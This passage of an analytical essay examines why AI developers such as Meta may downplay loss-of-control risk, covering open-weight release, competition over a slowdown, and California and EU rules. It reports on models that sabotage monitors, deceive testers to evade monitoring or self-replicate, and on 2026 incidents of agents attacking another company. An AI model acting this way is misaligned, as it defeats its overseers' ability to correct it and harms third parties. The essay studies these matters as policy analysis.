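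A developer that releases a model's weights can no longer correct a fault in every copy. This differs from loss of control in Meta's sense, because someone still runs each copy and can turn it off. If researchers discovered, a year after release, that a model sabotaged its monitors under certain conditions, its developer could withdraw a hosted model that day, but for an open model could only publish a warning and a better version.

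### Why giving a model away pays

Zuckerberg explained the business case in a July 2024 open letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. Meta does not make its money by selling access to models, so giving them away does not undercut its revenue as it would OpenAI's. If outside developers build on Meta's model, they improve the tools around it and make it cheaper to run, which benefits Meta because it uses the same model in its own products. Meta had already published designs for its servers and data centres, and Zuckerberg said this had saved the company billions of dollars because suppliers standardised on them.

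Mark Zuckerberg also wanted to avoid depending on a rival. Meta's apps run on Apple's phones under Apple's rules, which he described as a formative experience. An open model that much of the industry uses would make it harder for any one company to set similar rules for AI. He expected the field to stay competitive enough that releasing any one model would not give rivals a large advantage.

The Star's *Mark Zuckerberg, AI's 'open source' evangelist* (2024) reported a less flattering account from sceptics, who thought Meta had come late to AI and was trying to open up the field by giving away a powerful model. Both accounts can be true, since a company that is behind loses little by giving its model away and may reduce what its rivals can charge for theirs.

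Zuckerberg also argued that many organisations do not want a supplier that can change a model, alter its terms or stop serving them. Open models are therefore attractive partly because their developers can't patch or withdraw them without the user's agreement. If Meta kept a way to switch off every copy of Llama, it would keep the kind of control those users wanted to avoid.

The incentive is weaker for a company that sells access to its best models. It can also change with the company's strategy, as Meta's did when the company moved to closed models and later released open ones again.

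### How the incentive could shape what a company says

Suppose a company's safety framework promises that once a model can work alone for long periods, staff will monitor it in operation and keep the ability to shut it down. The company can keep this promise only if the weights stay private. It can avoid choosing between its promise and publication by leaving the risk out of its framework. Calling the risk theoretical is a convenient way to justify the omission, because critics cannot easily disprove the claim while nobody has observed the whole path to catastrophe.

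In his letter, Zuckerberg divided the harms of AI into intentional and unintentional ones. The unintentional harms included models copying themselves or pursuing a goal to humanity's detriment, which he associated with "science fiction scenarios". He argued that open models should be safer in this respect because many more people can examine them.

Open weights can help researchers find faults. Arditi and colleagues could study refusal closely because the weights were public, and their method could help researchers understand other tendencies, including dangerous ones. But finding a fault does not repair the copies that people have already downloaded. Openness therefore helps most when outsiders find a fault in a weak model before anyone builds a stronger one. It helps least when the fault appears only in a model already capable of serious harm.

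### California's shutdown duty

The State of California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, would have required developers, before training a covered model, to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown". It applied to models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million to train. The bill addressed loss of control as well as misuse. Besides weapons and cyberattacks, it covered mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage caused by a model acting with limited human oversight in ways that would be criminal for a person.

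The early text was hard on open developers. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee (2024), the March version required a shutdown capability, or "kill switch", from any developer that could not reasonably rule out that its model had a hazardous capability. A hazardous capability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts had retrained the model.

The AI Alliance, which promotes open AI and has Meta among its members, wrote in *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* that after a third party downloads an open model, "by design developers no longer have control over a model". It asked legislators to limit developers' duties to cases where they did have control. It acknowledged that no open model had yet reached the bill's computing threshold, but thought the bill would freeze open AI at its 2024 level.

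In June, before legislators had corrected the bill's wording, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) assured open developers that the shutdown duty covered only models they controlled, and that downloaded models would contain no kill switch. But the definition in the same document required a developer to be able to stop "a covered model", with no mention of who controlled it. Only the part about derivatives, which included copies, was limited to models the developer controlled. Brookings accepts that this could have confused people, but says that earlier versions had clearly required developer control and that critics had misrepresented them anyway.

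The objection continued into August, when Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, wrote in Fortune (2024) that developers would hesitate to build on programs that someone might delete. Zuckerberg had made the same point about customers two weeks earlier. Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024), three organisations that support open AI, told Wiener that they shared the aim of responsible development but wanted changes to protect the open-source community. The final amendments limited the shutdown duty to models "controlled by a developer". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024.

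Open developers had won the argument over the kill switch, but the final text still placed demands on them before release. They could not release a covered model if there was an unreasonable risk that it, or a copy modified by others, would cause or materially enable one of the listed harms. Their tests also had to address what others might do to the model later. Brookings notes that a jury might consider it unreasonable to publish a dangerous model whose safeguards people can remove cheaply. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* reported critics' fear that liability would discourage companies such as Meta from releasing weights.

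Bengio (2024) thought the bill struck the right balance. He supported the exception for models outside a developer's control, but argued that developers of much more capable open models would have to do more than forbid illegal uses in their terms. He pointed to an open model that people were using on a massive scale to make child sexual abuse images. Its terms prohibited this, but nobody could recall the released model.

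The dispute shows that open developers will resist a demand for post-release control. It is weaker evidence that this resistance leads them to call misalignment speculative. The AI Alliance objected on grounds of feasibility, and its objection would have been just as strong if everyone had agreed that the danger was close. Meta similarly complained of "unrealistic obligations on open source providers" in its letter to Wiener, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*.

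Mozilla (2024) did connect the two, calling the harms that the bill addressed "as of now theoretical". It applied the word to everything the bill targeted, including weapons. Mozilla, best known for the Firefox browser, does not have Meta's advertising business or its large models. It could have made the same statement out of a general belief in open software, without any plan to profit from releasing a model.

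### Misuse should have been the first risk to go

If open release made a company reluctant to admit dangers, it should be most reluctant to admit the danger of misuse. The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown* reports that critics of Meta's approach mainly worried about disinformation, cyber warfare and bioterrorism. A terrorist gains a great deal from a private copy that nobody monitors and that no longer refuses requests. Open release also makes a misaligned model somewhat more dangerous, but such a model can already cause harm inside the company that built it.

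Yet Meta (2025) covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, the risks that open release most directly worsens, and left out loss of control. The simple version of the explanation predicts the opposite.

Meta could acknowledge the danger of misuse and still release weights without breaking its commitments, because its safeguards mostly applied before release. If a model significantly helped someone towards one of the listed attacks, Meta would not release it and would limit access to a core research team. Meta could release a model that fell below that threshold. It did not promise to monitor copies that other people were running, and it listed better ways to monitor open models after release as a subject for future research.

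Meta could have treated loss of control the same way, by testing whether a model could evade its monitors and keeping the weights private if it could. Its practice of releasing weights openly did not prevent this, so the business model alone can't explain the omission.

A narrower version of the explanation remains plausible, because Meta's thresholds for misuse were unlikely to stop a release soon. Meta rated a model critical only if an attack would not have happened without it, and counted only outcomes that existing tools could not already produce. Meta did not exclude rival AI models from those tools, so as competitors improved, it could argue that its next release added little. That argument is harder to make about loss of control, since a new model that evades its monitors adds danger even if a rival's model already does the same.

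Testing behaviour before release is also less useful for open models. A developer can estimate the worst that a published model could do as a hacking tool by training it to hack as well as possible and measuring the result. But a good result on an honesty test applies only to the model as tested, because the next operator can change its behaviour. A developer that took misalignment seriously might find that it could never clear an open model for release, which would be a strong commercial reason to treat it as speculative.

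But open release also makes it more important to know whether a model can fool its tests. Meta acknowledged in 2025 that a model's ability to deceive could make evaluations unreliable. Later monitoring may catch a hosted model that deceives its testers, but testing is the developer's last chance to find the problem in a model whose weights it publishes.

Meta was also becoming more selective about open release before it changed its framework. In July 2025, Zuckerberg linked the need for care over what to open-source to the risks of superintelligence (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'*). If the company was already prepared to keep some weights private, it would have had less to lose by admitting another reason to do so.

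When Meta added loss of control as a risk in April 2026, it wrote that catastrophes involving cyberattacks or chemical and biological weapons were more likely to come from adversarial use of closed or open models. Loss of control, it wrote, might occur "with similar probability with any type of deployment", including use inside the company. The July 2026 incidents support this, since they involved agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were themselves testing. If Meta is right, leaving the risk out earlier did little to protect the case for open weights.

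The claim that the risk is equal under every kind of release is also convenient for a company that publishes weights, because it means the risk is no argument against publishing them. The claim addresses only how likely loss of control is and leaves out how easily people could recover. A developer can try to stop a hosted model everywhere, but stopping an open one would require the cooperation of everyone who runs a copy. Meta set thresholds for two failures, one of which is losing the ability to monitor a model in operation. When Meta publishes weights, it gives up that ability and leaves monitoring to other people.

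Elsewhere in the 2026 text, Meta does treat open release as a more serious step. It assumes that attackers may retrain a published model, and it requires an updated risk report if moving a model from closed to open release materially changes its assessment. Its example of acceptable performance on biological weapons is a model that refuses or safely answers at least 80% of test requests, and 40% under a range of attacks. A high-risk open model would probably fail that standard once retrained, so in practice Meta's rules would push such a model towards closed release.

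### Developers that publish weights and name the risk

OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, in August 2025. The company wrote in the model card that determined attackers could retrain the models, and that it could not then add safeguards or revoke access. Its framework nonetheless had an entry for AI self-improvement, and its leaders had spoken publicly about extinction.

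*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI simulated an attacker to help decide whether to release the model. The researchers trained it to be as capable as possible in biology, using tasks related to creating biological threats with web browsing, and in cybersecurity, using hacking challenges. The retrained model still performed worse than OpenAI's o3, a hosted model that the company had placed below its High threshold in both areas. Compared with other open models, it may have been slightly more capable in biology, but it did not substantially advance what was available. These results contributed to the decision to release the model.

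OpenAI's handling of gpt-oss is the best example of how a developer can reconcile open release with a safety framework, but its fine-tuning tests covered only misuse. OpenAI checked the ordinary version of gpt-oss for self-improvement ability, but Wallace and colleagues did not train a version to maximize that ability or to resist oversight. The company also had little money at stake, because it kept its best models closed and launched a stronger one, GPT-5, two days later.

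The same qualification applies to Google DeepMind and xAI. Both named misalignment or loss of control in their frameworks, and both have published weights, Google for its small Gemma models and xAI for older versions of Grok. So a company can name these risks and still publish weights, but none of these three makes open release its main strategy.

Chinese developers are a better test, because several of them have made open release central to their strategy. In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute that publishes the weights of its Intern models, issued a *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* with Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation. Loss of control is one of the framework's four risk categories, alongside misuse, accidents and systemic risks. The laboratory also tested recent models for dangers including self-replication, deception and collusion between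 agents, and reported that none had crossed its red lines.

But a state-backed institute is under less commercial pressure than a company, and official policy in China makes the subject easier to raise. A September 2024 governance framework from a national standards committee mentions that AI could copy itself, seek power and try to take control from people. DeepSeek and Alibaba, whose open models have far more users, would be the most revealing cases, but neither is among the twelve companies on METR's list.

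Mistral fits the explanation better. It became known for its open-weight models, and its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, told the *New York Times* in April 2024 that talk of artificial general intelligence was about "creating God". The motive is still uncertain, because Mistral also sells access to closed models and Mensch may just think the idea is unscientific.

### Dismissal without open weights

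Some of the strongest dismissals came from people with no need to defend open release. When Bezos called AI overlords overhyped in 2018, Amazon had no large language model to release or withhold, and the advanced models it built later were hosted. Huang's company, Nvidia, publishes some models, but its main business is selling chips to both open and closed developers. Leaders can therefore dismiss misalignment without having open weights to defend, though open release may strengthen the dismissal at a company such as Meta.

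LeCun still has a stake in openness, but his support for it evidently did not depend on Meta's strategy. In the 2026 speech that Belshaw transcribed, he was no longer at Meta but still argued for open AI. He said that he had tried to persuade Meta's leaders to take an important part in an international effort to train an open model, and that this "didn't quite fly". He then helped to start such a project with colleagues at the AI Alliance.

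LeCun also called the dangers of people using AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons "very widely overstated", and compared restricting access to AI with restricting the printing press. The commercial explanation would lead us to expect a defender of open weights to play down misuse. But Meta, which had much more money at stake than he did, had written thresholds for those same dangers into its policy more than a year earlier.

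## Competition between developers

Competition might explain Huang's dismissals, though open release cannot. If governments and companies agreed that misalignment was a serious danger, an obvious response would be for everyone to build more slowly, which would help some companies and hurt others. A company that expects to lose from a slowdown has a reason to play down the danger.

### When a slowdown freezes the ranking

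A developer that is behind spends heavily in the hope of catching up. If all developers slow down together, it stays behind, while the leader keeps its customers and spends less on training.

In a hypothetical market, customers spend $100 billion a year, 70% of it with the leading developer and the rest with a trailing one. If both race, better models raise next year's spending to $120 billion, and the trailing developer has some chance of catching up and taking half the market. If both slow down, spending and market shares stay the same, and each saves $10 billion on training.

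| Invented figures, next year, in billions of dollars | Leader | Trailing firm |
|---|---|---|
| Race, even chance that the trailing firm catches up | 72 | 48 |
| Race, no chance that it catches up | 84 | 36 |
| Common slowdown, counting the savings on training | 80 | 40 |

If the trailing firm has an even chance of catching up, it loses $8 billion from a slowdown and the leader gains $8 billion. If it has no chance, it gains $4 billion and the leader loses $4 billion. A slowdown therefore costs the trailing firm more than the leader only if the trailing firm's chance of catching up is greater than one in six.

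The table leaves out the risk of disaster. Suppose racing might cause a disaster that wiped out both companies' sales, and slowing down would prevent it. A trailing firm that cared only about its own money and had an even chance of catching up would still race unless it put the chance of disaster above one in six. The leader would prefer to slow down even if it thought the chance was zero. The trailing firm therefore has a motive to keep its public estimate of the danger low, because a high estimate would commit it to a slowdown that would lose it money.

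In 2026 Meta looked much like the trailing firm. Hindustan Times' *Zuckerberg reveals uncertainty behind Meta's $200 billion AI push* reported that Zuckerberg recalled asking his chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, whether committing $100 billion or $200 billion would work. Wang said it was "not clear at all". Investors were waiting to see whether a new model had closed the gap with OpenAI and Anthropic. Barmann (2026), in *You Know Who Doesn't Want the AI Race to Slow Down*, wrote that Zuckerberg did not want anyone to stop Meta from catching up, but offered no evidence of Zuckerberg's motives beyond Meta's obvious interest.

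A developer that slowed down could realistically save money on training. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, and only 27% of that went to serving paid use, according to the Hungarian business report *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia* (Világgazdaság, 2026). The other $6.5 billion or so covered training, research and free users, among other things. The report concluded that a slower pace could make Anthropic more efficient.

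The assumption that a slowdown would preserve the ranking of developers is less secure, because the effect depends on what the rules restrict. A limit that applies only to models more capable than any before them would hold back the leading developer and let the others catch up. A trailing firm should welcome such a limit, and should prefer even more that the leaders slow down voluntarily while it continues.

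### Calling rivals' warnings self-serving

A developer can also gain by attacking the motives of rivals who warn of catastrophe. If customers and politicians come to believe that these warnings are a sales technique, they will see the rivals as manipulative and the sceptical developer as practical. Its scepticism may also attract engineers who dislike being told that their work could end the world.

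LeCun made the best-known charge of this kind in October 2023, shortly before the British government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. He told the *Financial Times* that regulating AI research could lead to "regulatory capture", in which established companies shape the rules to protect themselves from competition. The Decoder reported that he blamed a "superiority complex" among leading companies that thought only they could be trusted to develop AI safely, and called this attitude "incredibly arrogant". In a post on X later that month, he accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of attempting regulatory capture.

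LeCun presented Meta's open models as the alternative, arguing that they encouraged competition and let more people take part. With the same argument, he opposed regulation, discredited three competitors and recommended his employer's product. By December 2024, according to The Obsolete Newsletter, the Republican politicians Ted Cruz and JD Vance had also made versions of the claim that AI companies were exaggerating the danger for their own benefit.

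That shows the charge was useful to Meta, but not that LeCun made it for that reason. He already thought the danger was remote, and someone who thinks so will naturally look for another explanation of why well-informed competitors keep warning about it. According to the newsletter, Google and OpenAI both later opposed California's SB 1047, which is hard to reconcile with the charge.

### Selling to everyone in the race

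Suppliers don't need any particular developer to win. In the hypothetical example, the two companies together save $20 billion on training, much of which chipmakers and data centres would have earned. Suppliers lose this revenue whether or not the trailing firm could have caught up, so they have a steadier interest in speed than any developer.

Huang's statements fit this explanation well. At Salesforce's Dreamforce conference on 15 September 2026, he said that a company should pause if it found that a product was unsafe, but that otherwise companies should "run as fast as they can". He called the choice between speed and safety a false one (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Mark Zuckerberg says market forces can keep AI safe*, 2026). In early December, he told Congress that winning the global AI competition was imperative for national security and prosperity (L.A. Times, *The AI backlash has arrived. Silicon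 Valley refuses to blink*, 2026).

Other suppliers with a similar interest behaved differently. The Obsolete Newsletter found no public statement on extinction from C.C. Wei, the head of TSMC, which makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips. Microsoft, Google and Musk all sell computing power to AI developers, yet in September 2026 Nadella, Hassabis and Musk all supported a call to slow down. Selling to the whole industry may make it more attractive to dismiss the risk, but suppliers clearly don't have to dismiss it.

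### The dispute of September 2026

On 12 September 2026, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors and that OpenAI's agents had just attacked another company. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers.

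Amodei's plan had three steps. Developers would give independent evaluators access similar to that of employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step without waiting for other developers. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Keeping that advantage would reassure a leading developer, but a trailing one would object to it.

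*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Nadella joined them the next day. The table draws mainly on *Should frontier AI development slow down* (The Indian Express) and *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026), and its descriptions of each company's place in the race are approximate.

| Speaker | Company's place | Position |
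|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Anthropic, a leader | Embedded evaluators, then coordinated limits on pace |
| Altman | OpenAI, a leader | Agreed; would adopt the evaluators and welcomed federal rules |
| Hassabis | Google DeepMind, a leader | Agreed; wanted a standards body to test models before release |
| Musk | xAI, behind the leaders | "Dario is right"; wanted rivals to review each other's models before release |
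| Nadella | Microsoft, whose own models trail | Backed independent auditors; wanted both open and closed models to thrive |
| Zuckerberg | Meta, behind the leaders | Each laboratory should set its own pace |
| Gomez | Cohere, a small developer | Called the proposal "a cartel by any other name" |
| Huang | Nvidia, a supplier | Companies can solve safety problems without new laws or a common slowdown |

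Several supporters endorsed a version that suited their own companies. Musk's peer review would give xAI an early look at the leading developers' models. Nadella said that no handful of entities should control the frontier and that firms should not depend on a single model provider, a principle that suits Microsoft because it sells access to many developers' models. IBTimes Australia's *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call* pointed out that Anthropic was also a major customer for Musk's data-centre capacity. A slowdown would reduce Anthropic's need for that capacity, so the relationship could have given Musk reason to support or oppose one.

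Zuckerberg answered on 15 September with his argument from market incentives. He did not name Amodei, but he contrasted Meta's delay of Muse with other companies' calls for joint action: "We didn't call for everyone else to do this before we would." He also said that devoting most computing power to serving people, rather than to a race towards self-improving AI, was one of the best ways to develop the technology safely (quoted in ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026)). Meta had launched Muse, a consumer product, earlier that month, so he was also describing what Meta was selling.

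In *Exclusive Mark Zuckerberg interview* (Stern, 2026), conducted a few days later, Zuckerberg said he saw no need for "industrywide coordination" and that each laboratory should take whatever time it needed when it found problems. That arrangement is the most attractive one for a trailing firm like Meta, because leaders worried about their models would slow down while Meta could keep going unless it found a problem of its own. But if Meta really was using most of its computing power to serve users, it would have lost less from a pause in training than its spending suggests.

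Neither Zuckerberg nor Huang called misalignment theoretical in this dispute. Zuckerberg treated misaligned agents as a fault that developers already had to fix, and Huang said that safety should be a top priority, but both objected to a common slowdown. The dispute is therefore good evidence that a company's place in the race affects what it says about a slowdown, and weaker evidence that its place affects what it says about the danger of misalignment.

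### What the leaders did next

David Sacks, an investor who often criticises Amodei, asked in September why companies that wanted a slowdown did not simply slow down. Anthropic partly did, delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. Amodei (2026) announced the delay on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he also proposed five principles for legislation, including a speed limit on AI that builds its own successors.

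A six-week delay is a real sacrifice if, as Amodei wrote, American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. But smaller research runs continued, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), and would make up some of the lost time. The announcement came eleven days after Anthropic's stock market listing raised $81.3 billion, so the company needed new money less than most of its rivals did. If slower development improves its profits, as Világgazdaság suggested, shareholders may not mind.

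Hours after Amodei's essay, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could surpass people. Google kept releasing models. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account on a partisan site, counted four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. These releases were consistent with Hassabis's position, since he had endorsed the direction of Amodei's plan but had not promised to stop releasing models. Still, Anthropic gave something up for its position and Google, on that evidence, had not.

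### The charge against those who warn

Companies that warn about misalignment have commercial motives too. Some critics call the warnings hype, because a product that could end the world must be powerful, and powerful products attract investors and customers. Critics also say the warnings help leading companies shut out competitors. These accusations are often made together, but the evidence for them differs.

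Huang made the first complaint a few days before Amodei's September essay. He said AI laboratories stressed security problems because they planned to sell cybersecurity products. "What better way to create demand than to create a problem?" he asked. Quartz made a milder complaint about Amodei's earlier essay on AI's dangers, published in January 2026. It said the argument might be sincere but called the timing "marketing-grade", because Anthropic updated its chatbot the same day.

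Amodei's November essay gives the critics some support. He wrote that many of the thousands of people Anthropic had recruited joined because of its responsible practices, and that these practices sometimes attracted customers too. He calls this a "race to the top" because other companies then copy the practices. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, suspects that some candidates praise the practices because Anthropic hires for cultural fit. Either way, a reputation for caution is commercially useful to Anthropic, much as a reputation for realism could be useful to Meta.

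Garrison Lovely, who writes The Obsolete Newsletter, argued against the hype theory in December 2024. He reasoned that if talk of extinction served technology companies' interests, the leaders of the largest ones should have promoted it most. Nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were then technology firms, and they had grown enormously since the release of ChatGPT. He found that most of their leaders dismissed the danger, played it down or avoided discussing it.

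This is strong evidence against a conspiracy among the technology giants, but much weaker evidence about start-ups. Apple and Amazon had large profits from other businesses and plenty to lose from public alarm, while a young laboratory with little revenue had to persuade investors that its technology would change the world. When a reader pointed out that Altman's record looked like that of someone who used the danger to raise support and later dropped the subject, Lovely largely agreed that this could have happened. He guessed that Altman had believed his own early warnings, and thought OpenAI had probably gained the most from the hype.

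Other evidence suggests that much of the concern is real. An anonymous employee at a leading AI company, who had an interest in the answer, told Lovely that they had discussed the subject privately with nearly everyone relevant and that the concern was "usually" genuine. Resignations are harder to explain as marketing. Shortly before Amodei's September essay, Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, warning that it and its competitors were racing to build systems they might not be able to control. Jon Benton, who had also recently left the company, said that AI companies were underinvesting in safety.

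The accusation that leading developers want to shut out competitors is better supported. Competition law normally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit output, and Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination would need government support. Aidan Gomez, Cohere's chief executive, objected that a few dominant Silicon Valley companies would write the rules for everyone else. In November, Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the video start-up Argil, argued that rules aimed at laboratories with large legal teams would let those laboratories write the rules and "close the club behind them".

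The rules Amodei proposed would apply to the most advanced developers, however, so a company like Argil could ignore them for a long time. They would matter to a company trying to join the leaders, which would have to pay for audits and evaluators and observe waiting periods, none of which the leaders faced when they were catching up. Freedom Bunker reported that Anthropic already kept new frontier models out of research on their successors for 14 days, and that Amodei wanted Congress to require 60 to 90 days. A company seeking only to burden others would have no reason to request a rule that binds it more tightly than its own policy does.

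Some critics think Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, asked for too little. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reported that Representative Greg Casar wanted to ban AI too powerful for people to control, and had proposed a bill to do so with Senator Bernie Sanders. Anthropic could not survive such a ban in its present form, so its preference for a limit on the pace of development is partly self-interested. But a sincere moderate who thought a ban would give China the lead would also prefer such a limit, and Amodei says this is his reason.

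### Companies that do not fit

If competition decided who worried about misalignment, leaders would warn and trailing developers would dismiss. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Cohere roughly followed that pattern in September 2026, but several others did not:

- xAI trailed the leaders, yet Musk backed the slowdown and its framework covers loss of control. His warnings also began years before he founded the company.
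- Microsoft's own models trailed too, and Nadella still backed Amodei. His unworried remark of 2023 came when Microsoft was OpenAI's closest partner and well placed in the race.
- Naver, the South Korean developer, was far from the lead and named loss of control in its framework anyway.
- Google had some of the best models in the world, but its chief executive, Pichai, said little about extinction while Hassabis warned of it.
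- Hugging Face, which distributes open models, was the company that OpenAI's agents attacked, and in September it agreed to be bought by Nvidia. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, criticised closed laboratories but did not play down the danger, and the company asked to join Anthropic's evaluator programme.

Anthropic's early history also fits poorly with the idea that trailing firms have an incentive to be sceptical of misalignment. It was founded after OpenAI and spent its first years behind it, but it warned about the danger anyway.

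Zuckerberg's history is also a problem for the explanation. He dismissed the idea of an AI takeover in 2016, before the race to build large language models began. He was already uncomfortable with the subject in 2014, when, according to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, which Lovely cites, he invited Musk to a meeting to persuade him to tone down his warnings, and brought Facebook researchers, including LeCun, for support. Metz writes that Zuckerberg did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world by moving suddenly into AI, which is a different motive from rivalry.

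## Avoiding regulation and liability

If Metz is right, Zuckerberg was worried about lawmakers in 2014, not rivals. A company that fears legislation has a reason to play down a danger whether or not it is ahead of its competitors or publishes its model weights. Fear of regulation could therefore explain cases that competition and open release do not.

A written admission of a danger is harder to take back than an executive's remark in an interview. Lawmakers can cite the admission as a reason to act, a regulator may be able to enforce the policy that contains it, and an injured person can use it in court to argue that the company foresaw the harm.

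The California Legislature cited developers' own policies at the start of *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53. Lawmakers observed that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry best practice, and argued that reporting had to become mandatory because not all developers reported consistently enough. By writing frameworks voluntarily, companies had helped to show that a legal requirement to do so was practical.

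### What California requires of a framework

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047, and it took effect in January 2026. It has no shutdown duty and relies mainly on disclosure. Its strictest duties fall on companies that have used more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model, or intend to, and whose group revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish a framework, comply with it, and describe in it how the company:

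- sets thresholds for catastrophic risk and tests models against them;
- chooses safeguards, and reviews them before it releases a model or uses one extensively in-house;
- uses outside assessors;
- protects unreleased weights and responds to safety incidents;
- manages catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets round oversight.

The definition of catastrophic risk covers a model that escapes control, but only above a high threshold of harm. There must be a "foreseeable and material" risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight,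 or "evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

A separate duty to report incidents covers some less harmful cases. A developer must tell the state within 15 days if a model deceives it to evade monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. It must alert the authorities within 24 hours if an incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

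A sceptical company could use the words "foreseeable and material" to argue that nobody can yet foresee a model evading control on that scale, and so set no threshold for it. It would be harder for the company to leave the subject out entirely, because the list of required contents includes models that get round oversight.

SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. A developer that sincerely doubts the risk and has decent arguments can therefore still call misalignment theoretical, but it would risk breaking the law if its own tests suggested otherwise.

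### A promise that others can enforce

Under California's SB 53, only the state Attorney General can seek penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation, and a company commits a violation if it fails to comply with its own framework (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, an unofficial copy of the Act). According to an analysis by the California Legislature, amendments cut the maximum from $10 million. They also exempted risk assessments for models used in-house from public disclosure, so developers send the state confidential summaries instead.

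OpenAI may have been the first company accused under this rule. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had ignored its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). OpenAI had rated the model as a high cybersecurity risk. For models with that rating, the framework required safeguards against misaligned behaviour, such as deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding abilities, and the group said OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

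OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods, and that its tests and internal experts had found no such ability in this one. It conceded that its wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive way to measure this ability. The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

The Midas Project could make this accusation only because OpenAI had written a rule about misalignment. Meta's framework had no such rule in February 2026, so Meta could not have broken one, although a critic could have asked whether the omission complied with SB 53. SB 53 therefore gives companies some incentive to promise little. It also lets them withdraw a promise if they publish the new text and a justification within 30 days.

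The fine is too small to worry a large developer. Florida's attorney general put OpenAI's value at over $850 billion in June 2026, so a $1 million fine would be about a millionth of that. Bad publicity could cost far more, and so could lawsuits, because the Act leaves people's rights under other laws intact.

### What the European code asks

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is more demanding about loss of control. Developers can choose to sign it to help show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act. Its safety chapter applies only to the most advanced models, which the Act treats as carrying systemic risk. Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

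The code defines loss of control as people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". This covers more cases than Meta's later definition or California's, because it sets no minimum number of casualties and, unlike Meta's, does not require that people be unable to regain control. The code lists misalignment as a possible cause, along with deception, power-seeking and resistance to changes in a model's goals.

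For each of the four risks, a signatory has to write scenarios of how the harm could happen, run tests, and decide which levels of risk it would accept. It also has to estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level any of its models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a set of probabilities, but the company has to justify it. A sceptical company can sign the code and still think loss of control is decades away, but it has to defend that forecast to the European AI Office.

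Signatories agree that reporting a serious incident is "not an admission of wrongdoing", evidently because companies worry about incriminating themselves. That assurance may reduce their fear of European regulators, but it would not stop an American plaintiff from using the report as evidence if a court allowed it.

Most of the largest Western developers signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The signatories listed in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral and Cohere. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta and Nvidia are not on the list. Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, said in July 2025 that the code created "legal uncertainties" and went far beyond the AI Act (Euronews, 2025).

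Kaplan's objection covered the whole code, which also deals with copyright and transparency, so it does not show that Meta objected to the part on loss of control. But Meta could have signed only the safety chapter, as xAI did, and it did not. Meta is still bound by the AI Act, under which the Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Meta, whose 2025 revenue was roughly $200 billion, the limit would be about $6 billion. Fines of that size give Meta good reason to be careful about what it signs, whatever its views on misalignment.

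### Foreseeable harm

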